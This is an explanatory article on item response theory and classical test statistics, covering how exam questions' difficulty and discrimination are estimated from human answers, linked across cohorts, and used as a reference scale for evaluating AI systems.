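# Human-calibrated test questions as a reference for evaluating AI systems

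## What do difficulty and discrimination mean for a test question?

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure knowledge, skills and other mental attributes with tests. Psychometricians routinely describe each exam question with two numbers, its difficulty and its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Testing bodies calculate these numbers from the answers of real candidates, from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands of them. They use the numbers to keep exams comparably difficult from year to year, and to choose the next question in computer tests that adapt to the candidate. Researchers now also use them to evaluate AI systems, since a language model can take most written exams that a person can.

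Psychometricians use "item" to mean a test question together with its scoring key. An examinee is a person who takes the test, while a respondent can be a person or an AI system.

AI developers usually report an exam result as the percentage of correct answers. If a system gets 70 of 100 items right, that figure doesn't show whether the 30 it missed were the hardest items or a mix of easy and hard ones, or whether the exam as a whole was easy. Hambleton and Jones (1993) explain in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* that an examinee's expected score falls on a hard test and rises on an easy one, while their ability stays the same. A percentage also weights every item equally. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that average accuracy doesn't distinguish items that nearly all models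 get right (or wrong) from items on which models differ sharply.

On a short test, luck can also give a less able examinee the higher score. *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* (Harris, 1989) lists the answers to 14 items from ten simulated examinees with known abilities. One with an ability of 0.64 got 6 items right, while another with an ability of −0.47 got 7.

### The answer key and the measured difficulty

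In machine learning, "ground truth" is whatever a researcher treats as correct when grading a system. Papers that use exam questions use the term for two different things, the answer key and the questions' difficulty as measured on people.

An answer key can mark the wrong option as correct. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) compares two sources of answer keys for the MIR, the exam that doctors in Spain sit for a place in specialist training. The sources agree on 730 of the 773 questions that both cover. Of the 43 disagreements, 30 are in the 2017 exam, which looks more like a fault in one source than 30 debatable questions. The answers of four language models also suggest a fault, because when all four agreed, they matched the key on only 36% of the 2017 questions, compared with 85–93% in every other year. Some questions are invalidated after the exam. *Decision and System One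 models in rheumatology* (2026), which also uses MIR questions, takes the Spanish health ministry's definitive key as its reference and records in a separate field whether each question was invalidated.

In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) use "ground truth" to mean difficulty. They asked ten language models to rate how hard 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, would be, and graded the ratings against official difficulty values released by INEP, the government institute behind the exam. The grade did not depend on whether a model could answer the questions. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) take the same approach with 528 items from PANCE, the certification exam for physician assistants in the United States, and 667 retired items from USMLE, the US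 medical licensing exam. The PANCE label is a difficulty parameter from a statistical model, while the USMLE label is a rescaled share of examinees who answered correctly.

A question's difficulty describes how a particular group of people performed on it. A testing body estimates it from a sample of that group, with a margin of error. A specialist can dispute the answer key to a medical question by reasoning about medicine, but cannot work out the question's difficulty that way. The ENEM values, for example, describe candidates in a Brazilian school exam. If university lecturers took the same exam, the answer key would not change, but the share of correct answers would rise. The group whose answers determine these values is called the reference population, and a reported difficulty is incomplete unless it names that group.

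### Facility and item-total correlation

Classical test theory, the older framework for describing items, uses two statistics per item. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) defines them in the usual way. Facility is the share of a group that answers the item correctly, so easier items have higher facility. Much of the literature writes facility as p and, confusingly, calls it "item difficulty". The item-total correlation is the correlation between the score on the item (1 or 0) and the score on the whole test.

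The correlation is the classical measure of discrimination. It is clearly positive when people who do well overall tend to get the item right and people who do badly tend to miss it. If it is near zero, the item does little to help measure what the rest of the test measures, and the test maker may drop it. A negative correlation suggests a problem with the item, possibly a wrong answer key that makes the strongest examinees lose the mark for picking the correct option.

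Both statistics depend on who takes the test. Suppose 45% of beginners, 62.5% of intermediate students and 91% of advanced students answer an item correctly. Three schools each give the item to 400 students, half from one level and half from another. The correlations below assume the test is long enough for the total score to accurately reflect a student's level.

| Students | Correct answers | Facility | Item-total correlation |
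|---|---|---|---|
| 200 beginners, 200 intermediate | 90 + 125 = 215 | 54% | 0.18 |
| 200 intermediate, 200 advanced | 125 + 182 = 307 | 77% | 0.34 |
| 200 beginners, 200 advanced | 90 + 182 = 272 | 68% | 0.49 |

The item is the same in every school, and a student at a given level has the same chance of answering it correctly in each. Yet the first school would classify it as a question of medium difficulty that barely discriminates, and the second as an easy one that discriminates tolerably well. The third school gets the highest correlation because its students vary most in ability. As Hambleton and Jones describe, facility is generally higher in samples of above-average ability, and the correlation is generally higher in mixed samples than in uniform ones.

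Group dependence does little harm while the sample resembles the people the test is meant for, and test makers have built thousands of good tests on these two statistics. It matters when someone compares items that different groups answered. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of school attainment, only fourth-graders answer the grade 4 items. A grade 4 item with a facility of 60% is therefore a very different question from a grade 12 item with the same facility, and a researcher who pools the two as "60% items" loses that difference.

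### The item response curve

Item response theory (IRT) avoids the problem by describing the chance of a correct answer as a function of ability, whereas facility is an average over a group. The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued for this approach in the early 1950s. Allen Birnbaum introduced the logistic formulas later that decade, and Georg Rasch published his own models in 1960.

The theory places respondents and items on one scale. A respondent's position on the scale is their ability, written θ (theta). The scale is usually set so that the reference population has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes values below −3 or above 3 rare. Each item has a curve, usually S-shaped, that gives the probability of a correct answer at every ability. The common versions of the theory differ in how many numbers they use to describe each curve.

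The one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, has only the difficulty b:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

In this model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty, b. The chance is 50% when ability equals b, 73% when ability is one unit above b, and 27% when it is one unit below. The model assumes that every item's curve is equally steep, which makes it simple to use but is seldom strictly true.

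The two-parameter model lets the steepness vary by adding the discrimination a:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When a is large, the curve rises steeply around b, so the item separates people just below b from people just above it very well, but hardly separates people who are all far above b or all far below it. According to Harris, a typically ranges up to about 2 for multiple-choice items.

The three-parameter model adds the guessing parameter c:

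P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter c is the curve's lower limit, the chance that an examinee of very low ability still picks the correct option. Estimates of c are typically below the rate expected from random guessing, which is 0.25 for a question with four options. *The Three-Parameter Model* (de Ayala, 2022) explains that this happens because the options are not equally attractive and examinees who don't know the answer do not choose among them at random. Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter formula, and setting a to 1 as well gives the one-parameter formula.

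For an item with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.25, an average examinee (θ = 0) has about a 45% probability of answering correctly, because −a(θ − b) equals 1, exp(1) is 2.718, and 0.25 + 0.75/3.718 is about 0.45. At θ = 1, the term −a(θ − b) is zero, so the fraction is half of 0.75 and the probability is 62.5%. At θ = 3, the probability is 0.25 + 0.75/1.135, or about 91%. The 45% means that about 45 out of 100 examinees with θ = 0 will get the item right or, equivalently, that one such examinee will correctly answer about 45 out of 100 items like this one.

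These are also the success rates of the beginner, intermediate and advanced students in the three schools. The same curve produced three facilities and three correlations, because facility is the average height of the curve over the abilities of the students who took the test.

### Reading b correctly

In all three models, b is the ability at which the curve is steepest. In the one- and two-parameter models, it is also the ability at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Some papers describe b as this 50% point, which is wrong when c is above zero. The chance at b is then (1 + c)/2, halfway between the guessing floor and certainty. For the item above, that chance is 62.5%, and the 50% point is well below b, at θ ≈ 0.31. Guessing also makes the curve less steep at b. De Ayala gives the slope there as 0.25a(1 − c), which is 0.19 for this item and would be 0.25 without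 guessing.

Ranking items by b can give a different order from ranking them by facility. Suppose a second item has a = 1, b = 0.5 and no guessing. Its b is lower than that of the item above, so it should be easier, yet an average examinee gets it right only 38% of the time, against 45% for the first. In a group of average examinees, the two rankings would therefore put this pair in opposite orders. Under the one-parameter model, the rankings always agree if the same people answered all the items. Otherwise, a researcher has to choose whether "difficulty" means b or facility.

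The value of b also depends on the model. Harris fitted all three models to the same data from 3,000 simulated examinees. For an item with a high guessing parameter (c = 0.27), the estimated difficulty was 0.39 under the three-parameter model and −0.06 under the two-parameter model. The two-parameter model has no guessing parameter, so correct guesses lower its estimate of the item's difficulty. Harris warns that values from different models are not directly comparable, and the same applies to b values that a researcher collects from several testing programmes.

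A smaller trap lies in the notation. Some programmes multiply a by 1.7 inside the exponent, a convention that brings the logistic curve close to one based on the normal distribution, which early IRT used. NCES's *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model* (2008), part of the technical documentation for NAEP, prints the formula with the factor; the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) is the agency that runs the survey. Takayama and Shimizu use 1.702. Brant and colleagues leave the factor out. The difficulty b keeps its meaning either way, but the same printed a stands for a steeper curve where the factor is present:

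| Ability θ | a = 1, b = 1, no guessing | a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.25 | The same with the factor 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2% | 26% | 25% |
| 0 | 27% | 45% | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 91% | 98% |

For an average examinee, the two conventions differ by about eight percentage points on this item. Säuberli and colleagues take their item parameters from NAEP and print the formula without the factor. Unless they rescaled a beforehand, the success rates they expect of an average student are somewhat too close to the rate for a student whose ability equals b, which is 62.5% on this item and varies with c. This would probably have little effect on the correlations they report, but a larger effect on any comparison of the percentages.

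### What the formulas take for granted

The curves also assume that a single ability accounts for most of the differences in people's performance. Harris says that real tests seldom, if ever, meet this condition exactly, and testing programmes work around it. NAEP, for example, splits reading into skills such as literary and informational reading and fits a separate scale to each. Some items belong to more than one scale and have different parameters on each, so a single question can have two official difficulties.

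Among examinees of the same ability, answers to different questions must also be independent. If an examinee of average ability has a 45% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, the chance of getting both right should be 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. Five questions on one reading passage may violate this requirement, because an examinee who misreads the opening paragraph may get several of them wrong.

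The same curve must also hold for every respondent, so two people with equal θ must have an equal chance of answering the item correctly, whatever else distinguishes them. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance, and Takayama and Shimizu explicitly assume it when they fit common item parameters to different groups of models. The assumption is not entirely safe even among people. De Ayala observes that c may describe the examinee more than the item, because some people guess more boldly or have more practice at taking tests than others of the same ability. Whether an AI system can share a curve with human examinees at all is a much harder question that needs separate evidence.

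Where the assumptions hold, a, b and c do not depend on how able the sample was, which is the main theoretical advantage of IRT over facility and the item-total correlation. This advantage exists only if the model fits the data, and Progar and Sočan (2008) note in *An empirical comparison of Item Response Theory and Classical Test Theory* that empirical studies often failed to find consistent differences between IRT and classical parameters. The scale's zero and unit also come from the reference population, so b = 1 means "one standard deviation above the average of these people". The b values from ENEM and PANCE therefore cannot be combined in one ranking, even in the ideal case where neither set depends on the sample.

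### A scale and a set of labels

Calibration means estimating item parameters from the answers of many respondents. In machine learning, the word more often refers to how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibrated items have two uses in evaluating AI systems.

Human-calibrated items can serve as a scale for measuring an AI system. The evaluator gives the system the items, scores its answers, and estimates the ability level θ that best explains its pattern of right and wrong answers, keeping the difficulty and discrimination values from the human data fixed. This estimate places the system relative to people and takes into account which items it missed as well as how many.

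Difficulty values can also serve as labels. The evaluator treats each item's b or facility as the correct answer to the question of how hard people find it, and checks whether something the AI system produces agrees. Brant and colleagues ask for a difficulty rating from 1 to 10 and rescale b to the same range, so that an item with b = 1 becomes a 7. Xiong and colleagues also ask models which of two items is harder. Säuberli and colleagues test whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct option on items that people find easier, without asking it to judge difficulty.

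A system can do well at answering test items and fail at predicting which ones people get wrong, or the reverse. If it answers every item correctly, no finite ability value (θ) fits its answers best, so the scale cannot place it, as with a person who gets full marks. An evaluator can still ask the system which items people would get wrong and grade the reply.

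## How are difficulty and discrimination estimated from thousands of human answers?

A testing body has to write a question and try it out on people before it can say how difficult the question is. *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009) describes this process for USMLE. Committees of physicians and other specialists write the items, about 50 a year per member. Editors at the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), one of the two organisations behind the exam, remove wording that would help test-wise candidates or add irrelevant difficulty. Each committee then meets for three days. Authors read their items aloud, and the committee accepts, rewrites or deletes each one, typically accepting at least 90%.

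NBME then puts the accepted items into live exams as unscored questions, and at least 200 examinees answer each one. An item generally goes forward only if its facility is between 30% and 97% and its discrimination is positive. A second committee then reviews the item and its statistics. It can approve the item for scored use, order another pretest after a small revision, return it to its writers for a major revision, or delete it. Approved items come up for review again after three years. NBME (2026) still describes much the same sequence, now with more than 400 experts on its committees.

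Examinees can't tell which questions are unscored, so they have the same reason to try on all of them. They also come from the same population as the people who will later be scored on those questions. PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds' school skills, uses a separate field trial instead. The OECD gives the translated questions to a sample of students in every participating country, checks that the questions work the same way across countries, and then considers whether to reject, revise or keep each one.

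### Giving each examinee only some of the items

A survey of a whole school subject needs more items than one student can answer. TIMSS 2007, an international study of mathematics and science, had 215 mathematics items for eighth-graders. Gonzalez and Rutkowski explain in *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments* that the organisers divided the items into 14 blocks and gave each student a booklet containing two of them. Each block appeared in two booklets.

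NCES's *Student Booklet Spiral Design* gives a smaller example from NAEP, with five blocks. Each of the ten possible pairs of blocks has its own booklet, and every block comes first in two booklets and second in two others. If 10,000 students take the booklets in equal numbers, each item gets 4,000 answers, although each student sees only two blocks.

Overlap between booklets connects their items. Answers from students who took blocks A and B show how A's items compare with B's, and answers from students who took B and C extend the comparison to C. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, note that with enough overlap, a single analysis puts all the items on one scale. If two groups shared no items and the organisers had not assigned students at random, nobody could tell whether lower scores in one group came from harder items or weaker students.

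Each item gets fewer answers under such a design, which makes its parameter estimates less precise. To measure this loss of precision, Gonzalez and Rutkowski simulated 4,000 examinees answering 56 items with known parameters. They then estimated the parameters from all the answers, and again from designs in which each examinee saw only some of the items.

| Items per examinee | Answers per item | Correlation with true difficulty | Correlation with true discrimination |
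|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4,000 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| 24 | about 1,700 | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| 16 | about 1,150 | 0.994 | 0.966 |
| 8 | about 570 | 0.983 | 0.936 |

With a seventh of the answers, the estimated difficulties still correlate closely with the true ones, but the discrimination estimates lose more accuracy. Correlations would probably be somewhat lower with real data, because the simulated examinees followed the two-parameter model exactly.

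### Two sets of unknowns

The testing body starts out knowing neither the examinees' abilities nor the items' curves. If it knew the abilities, it could estimate an item's curve by plotting success against ability, and if it knew the curves, it could estimate each person's ability from their answers. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. For one examinee and one item, the probability of the observed answer is P(θ) if it is right and 1 − P(θ) if it is wrong. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these probabilities over all examinees and items.

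No amount of data can determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability θ and every difficulty b changes neither the gaps θ − b nor the predicted probabilities. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination a also leaves the probabilities unchanged. So psychometricians have to set the zero and the unit by convention, usually from the reference population. In Rasch analysis, they often set the average item difficulty to 0 instead. The Rasch model fixes a at 1, which makes its unit the logit, a unit of log-odds. Raising θ − b by one logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. A Rasch difficulty of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the average person only if abilities have a standard deviation of one logit.

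Joint maximum likelihood is the most direct estimation method. It treats each person's ability as another unknown and estimates abilities and item parameters together. Its weakness is that each new examinee adds an unknown. Chen and colleagues explain that, with a fixed number of items, the item estimates do not converge on the true values even as the number of examinees grows without limit.

A test of two Rasch items shows how large the error in joint estimation can be. Suppose 300 people get only item 1 right, 100 get only item 2 right, and everyone else gets both or neither. Among people with exactly one correct answer, the model predicts that the odds of its being item 1 are exp(b₂ − b₁), whatever their ability. The observed odds are 3 to 1, so item 2 is harder by ln 3, or 1.10 logits. Joint estimation gives 2.20. It places each of these 400 people halfway between the two items, because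 their expected score has to equal 1. Their distance from item 1 is then half the gap between the items. That distance must be 1.10 logits to reproduce the 75% success rate on item 1, so the estimated gap is twice as large as it should be. The estimate would be the same with a million examinees in the same proportions. Adding items reduces the error. The usual correction multiplies the estimates by (k − 1)/k for k items, which is 0.5 for two items and 0.95 for twenty.

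The calculation that gave 1.10 is an example of conditional maximum likelihood. This method compares people with the same total score, so ability drops out of the formula. It works only for the Rasch family of models, where the total score contains all the information about ability in the answers. In the two-parameter model, which items a person got right also matters.

Marginal maximum likelihood avoids both problems, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the most widely used method today. It treats examinees as a random sample from a population and estimates the distribution of ability in that population, so the number of unknowns no longer grows with each examinee. A badly recruited cohort can violate the assumption of random sampling. Joint estimation is still a reasonable and much faster approximation when there are very many items and very many people.

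### The marginal method step by step

The marginal method was slow until Bock and Aitkin (1981), in *Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Item Parameters*, showed how to carry it out with an EM algorithm, which alternates between an expectation step and a maximisation step. Woodruff and Hanson (1996), in *Estimation of Item Response Models Using the EM Algorithm for Finite Mixtures*, work through a version in which ability can take only a fixed set of values.

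The program starts with provisional item parameters and a provisional share of the population at each ability value, θ. In the expectation step, it uses each examinee's answers to calculate the probability that they have each ability value. Suppose the provisional shares are 25% at θ = −1, 50% at θ = 0 and 25% at θ = 1, and three Rasch items have provisional difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. An examinee gets the first two items right and the third wrong.

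| Ability | Population share | Probability of these answers | Share × probability | Probability of this ability, given the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.030 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.322 | 0.080 | 33% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all three, 0.244. These answers are most probable at θ = 1, but twice as many people have θ = 0 as θ = 1, so 0 is the best guess for this examinee's ability.

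The program divides the examinee among the ability values rather than assigning them to just one, adding 0.12 of a person at −1, 0.55 at 0 and 0.33 at 1. It adds the same fractions to the counts of correct answers for the first two items, and nothing for the third. After doing this for everyone, it has the expected number of people, n, at each ability value, and the expected number of correct answers, r, to each item at that value.

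In the maximisation step, the program treats these counts as if someone had observed them. For each item, it looks for the parameters that maximise the sum, over all the ability values, of

r × log P(θ) + (n − r) × log(1 − P(θ))

This is now an ordinary curve-fitting problem. Suppose an item has 68 expected correct answers from 250 people at ability −1, 250 from 500 at 0, and 183 from 250 at 1. The success rates are then 27%, 50% and 73%. A Rasch curve with b = 0 gives the same rates, so the program sets the item's difficulty to about 0. It also updates the share of the population at each ability value to the expected number of people there divided by the total.

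The program then repeats the expectation step with the new parameters, which changes how it divides the examinees. The two steps alternate until the estimates barely change. The program can then stretch and shift the ability scale to a chosen mean and variance and convert the item parameters to match, as Woodruff and Hanson describe. Real programs use more than three ability values, but the procedure is the same. Bock and Aitkin's version estimates the shape of the ability distribution from the data. It also works for models in which the total score does not capture all the information about ability, such as those with discrimination and guessing parameters.

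### What a larger cohort buys

Estimates vary with the sample of examinees, even when the algorithm is perfect. The standard error measures this variation, and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the value for the whole population. For a facility p (the proportion of people who answer correctly) estimated from n people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a facility of 60%, it is about 2.8 percentage points with 300 examinees, which gives a range of roughly 54.5% to 65.5%. With 4,000 examinees, it falls to about 0.8 points, and the range narrows to roughly 58.5% to 61.5%.

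The standard error of a Rasch difficulty is approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)), which gives 0.12 logits for 300 examinees and 0.03 for 4,000. This approximation treats everyone as equally able. A spread of abilities makes the error somewhat larger, because people whose ability is far above or below an item's difficulty give predictable answers, which provide little information about that difficulty. If abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, the errors rise by about a tenth, to 0.13 and 0.035. *Standard errors*, from the manual for the Rasch program Winsteps, adds that reported errors leave out the imprecision in all the other estimates, which is usually about ten times smaller.

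A researcher who uses b values as labels should expect the labels of very easy and very hard items to be the least reliable. If 95% of 300 examinees answer an item correctly, the standard error of its facility is only 0.013, but that of its difficulty is about 0.26 logits, because only 15 examinees answered incorrectly.

Wright and Tennant (1996), in *Sample Size Again*, estimate that 200 people are enough to place a Rasch difficulty within half a logit with 99% confidence. That is adequate for the USMLE pretest, which mainly has to catch items that are far too easy, far too hard or defective, but it is poor evidence for ranking items of similar difficulty. If 60% of one group of 200 answer an item correctly and 65% of another group of 200 answer a second item correctly, the difference has a standard error of about five percentage points, as large as the difference itself.

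Estimating discrimination takes more people than estimating difficulty because it depends on a difference between groups. Suppose 60% of 300 examinees answer an item correctly, with 71% success in the stronger half and 49% in the weaker. The standard error is 2.8 percentage points for the overall success rate but 5.5 for the 22-point difference between the halves. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 points, which would mean anything from a very flat curve to a fairly steep one.

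The guessing parameter is even harder to estimate. Thissen and Wainer (1983), in *Item Response Theory*, calculated the sample needed to estimate an item's difficulty with a standard error of 0.05, which makes roughly one decimal place reliable. For items of typical steepness with difficulties between −2 and 2, the worst case requires 2,500 examinees under the one-parameter model, 7,500 under the two-parameter model and 67,000 under the three-parameter model. These are lower limits because the calculation assumes that the examinees' abilities are known and the model is correct.

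The lower limit of the success rate, c, is hardest to estimate for easy items. On an item with difficulty b = −1 and discrimination a = 1.5, the success rate gets close to c only at abilities of about −3 or below. In a normally distributed cohort of 2,500, only about three people are that weak, so the data provide little evidence of whether c is 0.1 or 0.3. This makes b uncertain too, because a curve with a higher c and a higher b can fit everyone else's answers almost equally well.

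Thissen and Wainer recommend trying simpler models first and using something other than unrestricted maximum likelihood for the three-parameter model. De Gruijter's *A Comment on 'Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory'* discusses one remedy, a prior distribution for c. The prior is a starting assumption about plausible values, for example that c is probably near 0.2, which the data can then shift. For an easy item, though, the published value of c may come largely from the prior.

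Other researchers suggest far smaller samples. In *Recovery of two- and three-parameter logistic item characteristic curves*, Hulin, Lissak and Drasgow (1982) simulated answers from up to 2,000 examinees. They found 500 examinees and 30 items adequate for some purposes under the two-parameter model, and considered 1,000 examinees and 60 items necessary for high accuracy under the three-parameter model. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), an analysis of a physics test, reports that recommended minimum sample sizes for the two-parameter model range from 200 to 500.

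The gap between 1,000 and 67,000 comes largely from different definitions of accuracy. Hulin and colleagues mainly measured how far the estimated curve was from the true one. Errors in b and c can partly cancel, so the curve can be about right even when both numbers are wrong. Someone who scores respondents with the whole curve can therefore use a smaller cohort than someone who uses b alone as a label for difficulty.

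Later analyses may omit this uncertainty. Xi and Mazzeo, in *Impact of Per-Item Sample Size*, note that NAEP treats its estimated item parameters as fixed and known when it calculates results for groups of students. The published errors for those results therefore exclude calibration error.

### Checking items against the model

An estimation program returns a difficulty and a discrimination even when an item's answers don't fit the model's curve, so psychometricians compare predicted and observed success. For a test on light and spectroscopy, *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) grouped students into narrow bands of estimated ability, mostly 0.1 logits wide. For each item, the researchers compared the score in every band with the three-parameter model's prediction and combined the gaps into a chi-square statistic. This statistic divided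 by its degrees of freedom should be about 1 if the gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and for most items it was close to 1.

Rasch analysts often use the infit mean square, which is the sum of the squared differences between the answers (1 or 0) and their predicted probabilities, divided by the sum the model predicts. A value of 1 means the answers are as noisy as the model predicts, and larger values mean too many able people missed the item or too many weak people got it right. *How Much is Enough?*, a note on Rasch practice, gives 0.8 to 1.2 as the usual acceptable range but calls it a rule of thumb.

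In large samples, even small departures from a model can be statistically significant. Chen and colleagues observe that item response models typically fail overall fit tests on real data once the sample is reasonably large, because every model is only an approximation. In the Force Concept Inventory study, some items departed significantly from the two-parameter model, but none of the departures amounted to even a small effect. The authors kept the model, which seems right, because misfit matters when it is big enough to change a score or the order of the items.

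A wrong answer key produces an obvious misfit. In the previous section's example, 45% of beginners, 62.5% of intermediate students and 91% of advanced students answer an item correctly. Suppose the item has four options, and students who get it wrong choose equally among the other three. If the key marks one of those three as correct, the apparent success rates become 18%, 12.5% and 3%. The item then looks extremely hard and has negative discrimination. In a group with equal numbers from each level, its facility would be 11%, so it would fail both of the USMLE criteria.

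Less extreme values are harder to interpret. An item can have a discrimination near zero because it has two defensible answers or covers a topic that the rest of the test does not. A very easy item has a low item-total correlation partly because almost everyone gets it right. With 200 examinees, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, so an item with a true correlation of 0.05 will come out negative by chance about a quarter of the time. A low value is a reason for a specialist to reread the question and its answer key.

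The choice of model affects how visible such faults are. *Rasch Dichotomous Model vs Birnbaum 3-PL Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, which takes the Rasch side in a long dispute, argues that a wrong answer key shows up as misfit in a Rasch analysis, whereas the three-parameter model fits the item by lowering its estimated discrimination, a. A good fit statistic therefore does not rule out a faulty item in a bank calibrated with two or three parameters, and anyone using the bank should also look at items with unusually low discrimination.

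### Errors that more examinees do not remove

Standard errors measure only chance variation in the sample. They assume that examinees come from the intended population and do their best on every item. Wright and Tennant warn that 200 incorrect administrations are never as good as 50 correct ones.

Low motivation can bias the estimates in a field trial where nobody's marks depend on the result. Suppose 10% of examinees choose at random among four options. An item that 70% would otherwise answer correctly then has a facility (proportion correct) of 65.5%. With 300 examinees, this error of 4.5 points is less than twice the standard error and could pass unnoticed. With 4,000, it is about six times the standard error, because the larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. An item with a true facility of 30% drops only to 29.5%, since random guessing succeeds 25% of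 the time, almost as often as real effort. Unmotivated examinees make easy items look harder while leaving hard ones nearly unchanged, which narrows the measured differences between items. They can also distort discrimination, because a capable person who isn't trying looks like a weak one.

A self-selected cohort causes a different error. If volunteers are on average half a standard deviation more able than the target population, and equally varied, an item with difficulty b = 1 for the population will have b = 0.5 when the analyst sets the volunteers' mean to zero. All the difficulties shift by the same amount, so the analyst can measure and correct the shift using items that a properly sampled group also answered. Differences in what the volunteers have studied are harder to correct. If many of them took the same preparation course, the topics it covered will look easier relative to the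 rest, and the items' order of difficulty will change.

Adaptive tests give stronger students harder questions, so an item may get few answers from people at one end of the ability range. The analyst needs those answers to estimate the item's curve. According to OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), the mathematics test randomly assigned 25% of students to a non-adaptive form so that students across a broad range of ability would answer the items.

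Time pressure mostly affects items near the end of a test. If 15% of examinees never reach the last item and 60% of the others get it right, its facility is 51% when the analyst counts the missing answers as wrong and 60% when the analyst leaves them out. The 51% figure mixes the difficulty of the item with the speed of the examinees. The 60% figure is accurate only if the slow examinees would have done as well as the others, which is often doubtful.

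An item's position can affect its difficulty even when everyone finishes, because people get tired or learn from earlier questions. Gonzalez and Rutkowski warn that the order of items within a block can have this effect, and they treat the same items in a new order as a different test form until evidence shows that the results are comparable. Rotating blocks through the booklets, as NAEP does, spreads the effect evenly across blocks. The resulting difficulty is an average over the positions used, and the item may be easier or harder when later presented alone. Wright (1993) observes in *Anchoring & Standard-Errors* that when an item's difficulty changes noticeably between administrations, the cause is more often a real change in how the item works than random variation in the answers.

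## What makes a calibrated question bank useful as a reference scale?

Each calibration normally sets its own cohort's average ability to zero, so b values from separate cohorts are not directly comparable. Psychometricians correct for this by linking, which places parameters from different cohorts or test forms on one scale. An item bank is a set of items whose parameters are already on a common scale.

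### Linking through anchor items

Analysts usually link two cohorts through anchor items, questions that both cohorts answer. For example, a testing body might include four of last year's items in this year's exam and fit a Rasch model to each year's answers separately.

| Item | Difficulty in first cohort | Difficulty in second cohort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
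| Anchor 2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Anchor 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Anchor 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| New item | not used | 0.7 | |

All four anchors are 0.3 logits easier in the second cohort's analysis. Their wording is the same, so the most likely explanation is that the second cohort is 0.3 logits more able on average, which puts the zero of its scale 0.3 higher. The analyst adds 0.3 to every difficulty and ability from the second analysis, which moves the new item from 0.7 to 1.0. Without this adjustment, the new item would look easier than anchor 4, which has a difficulty of 0.9 on the first scale, even though the second cohort found the new item harder.

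With real data, the changes scatter around their average because of sampling error. If 300 people in each cohort answer an item, the standard error is about 0.13 logits for each estimate and about 0.18 for the change between them. Averaging the change over four anchors reduces the standard error to about 0.09, and over twenty anchors to about 0.04.

If abilities are also more spread out in one cohort than in the other, the two scales have different units. The analyst then needs a multiplier k as well as a shift d:

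b(first scale) = k × b(second scale) + d

a(first scale) = a(second scale) / k

With k = 1.2 and d = 0.3, an item with b = 0.7 and a = 1.2 on the second scale has b = 1.14 and a = 1 on the first. The predicted chances of success stay the same.

People with scores on both scales can also provide the link. In *Next-generation Enem assessment with fewer items and high reliability using CAT*, Jaloto and Primi (2023) wanted to put ENEM items from 2009 to 2019 on one scale, but INEP had not yet published the items' parameters. They calibrated each exam on a sample of up to about 5,000 candidates, then chose k and d so that their scores for these candidates had the same mean and standard deviation as the official scores. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 or higher in every exam.

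The organisers of TIMSS link two rounds by analysing them together. *TIMSS 2023 Achievement Scaling Implementation* (Fishbein, Yin and Bezirhan, 2024) describes a joint analysis of 303 eighth-grade mathematics items, 103 of which students answered in both 2019 and 2023. Each shared item gets one set of parameters, while each country gets its own distribution of ability. The analysis also re-estimates the 2019 results. The analysts find the multiplier and shift that give these estimates the same mean and standard deviation as the published 2019 results, then apply the same conversion to 2023. They linked 2019 to 2015 in a similar way, and a chain of such links goes back to 1995.

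Even when the overall mean matches, the averages for individual countries can differ. Fishbein and colleagues found that most countries' re-estimated 2019 averages were within two points of the published ones, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. A few differed by up to four points, mainly because the new analysis no longer counted skipped questions as wrong. The published margins of error for TIMSS do not include these differences.

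### Scales with an average of 500

Testing bodies rarely publish abilities as values such as −0.4. They convert these values to a scale with no negative numbers, often one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean and standard deviation describe the group used to set up the scale, which may not be the group that took the latest test.

On the TIMSS scale, 500 is the average of the national averages in 1995. The conversion from θ to scale scores for eighth-grade mathematics in 2023 was roughly 465 + 124θ, so a student with θ = 0 in the joint analysis scored about 465 and one with θ = 1 about 589. Using 500 + 100θ instead would overstate the first score by about 35 points and the second by about 11.

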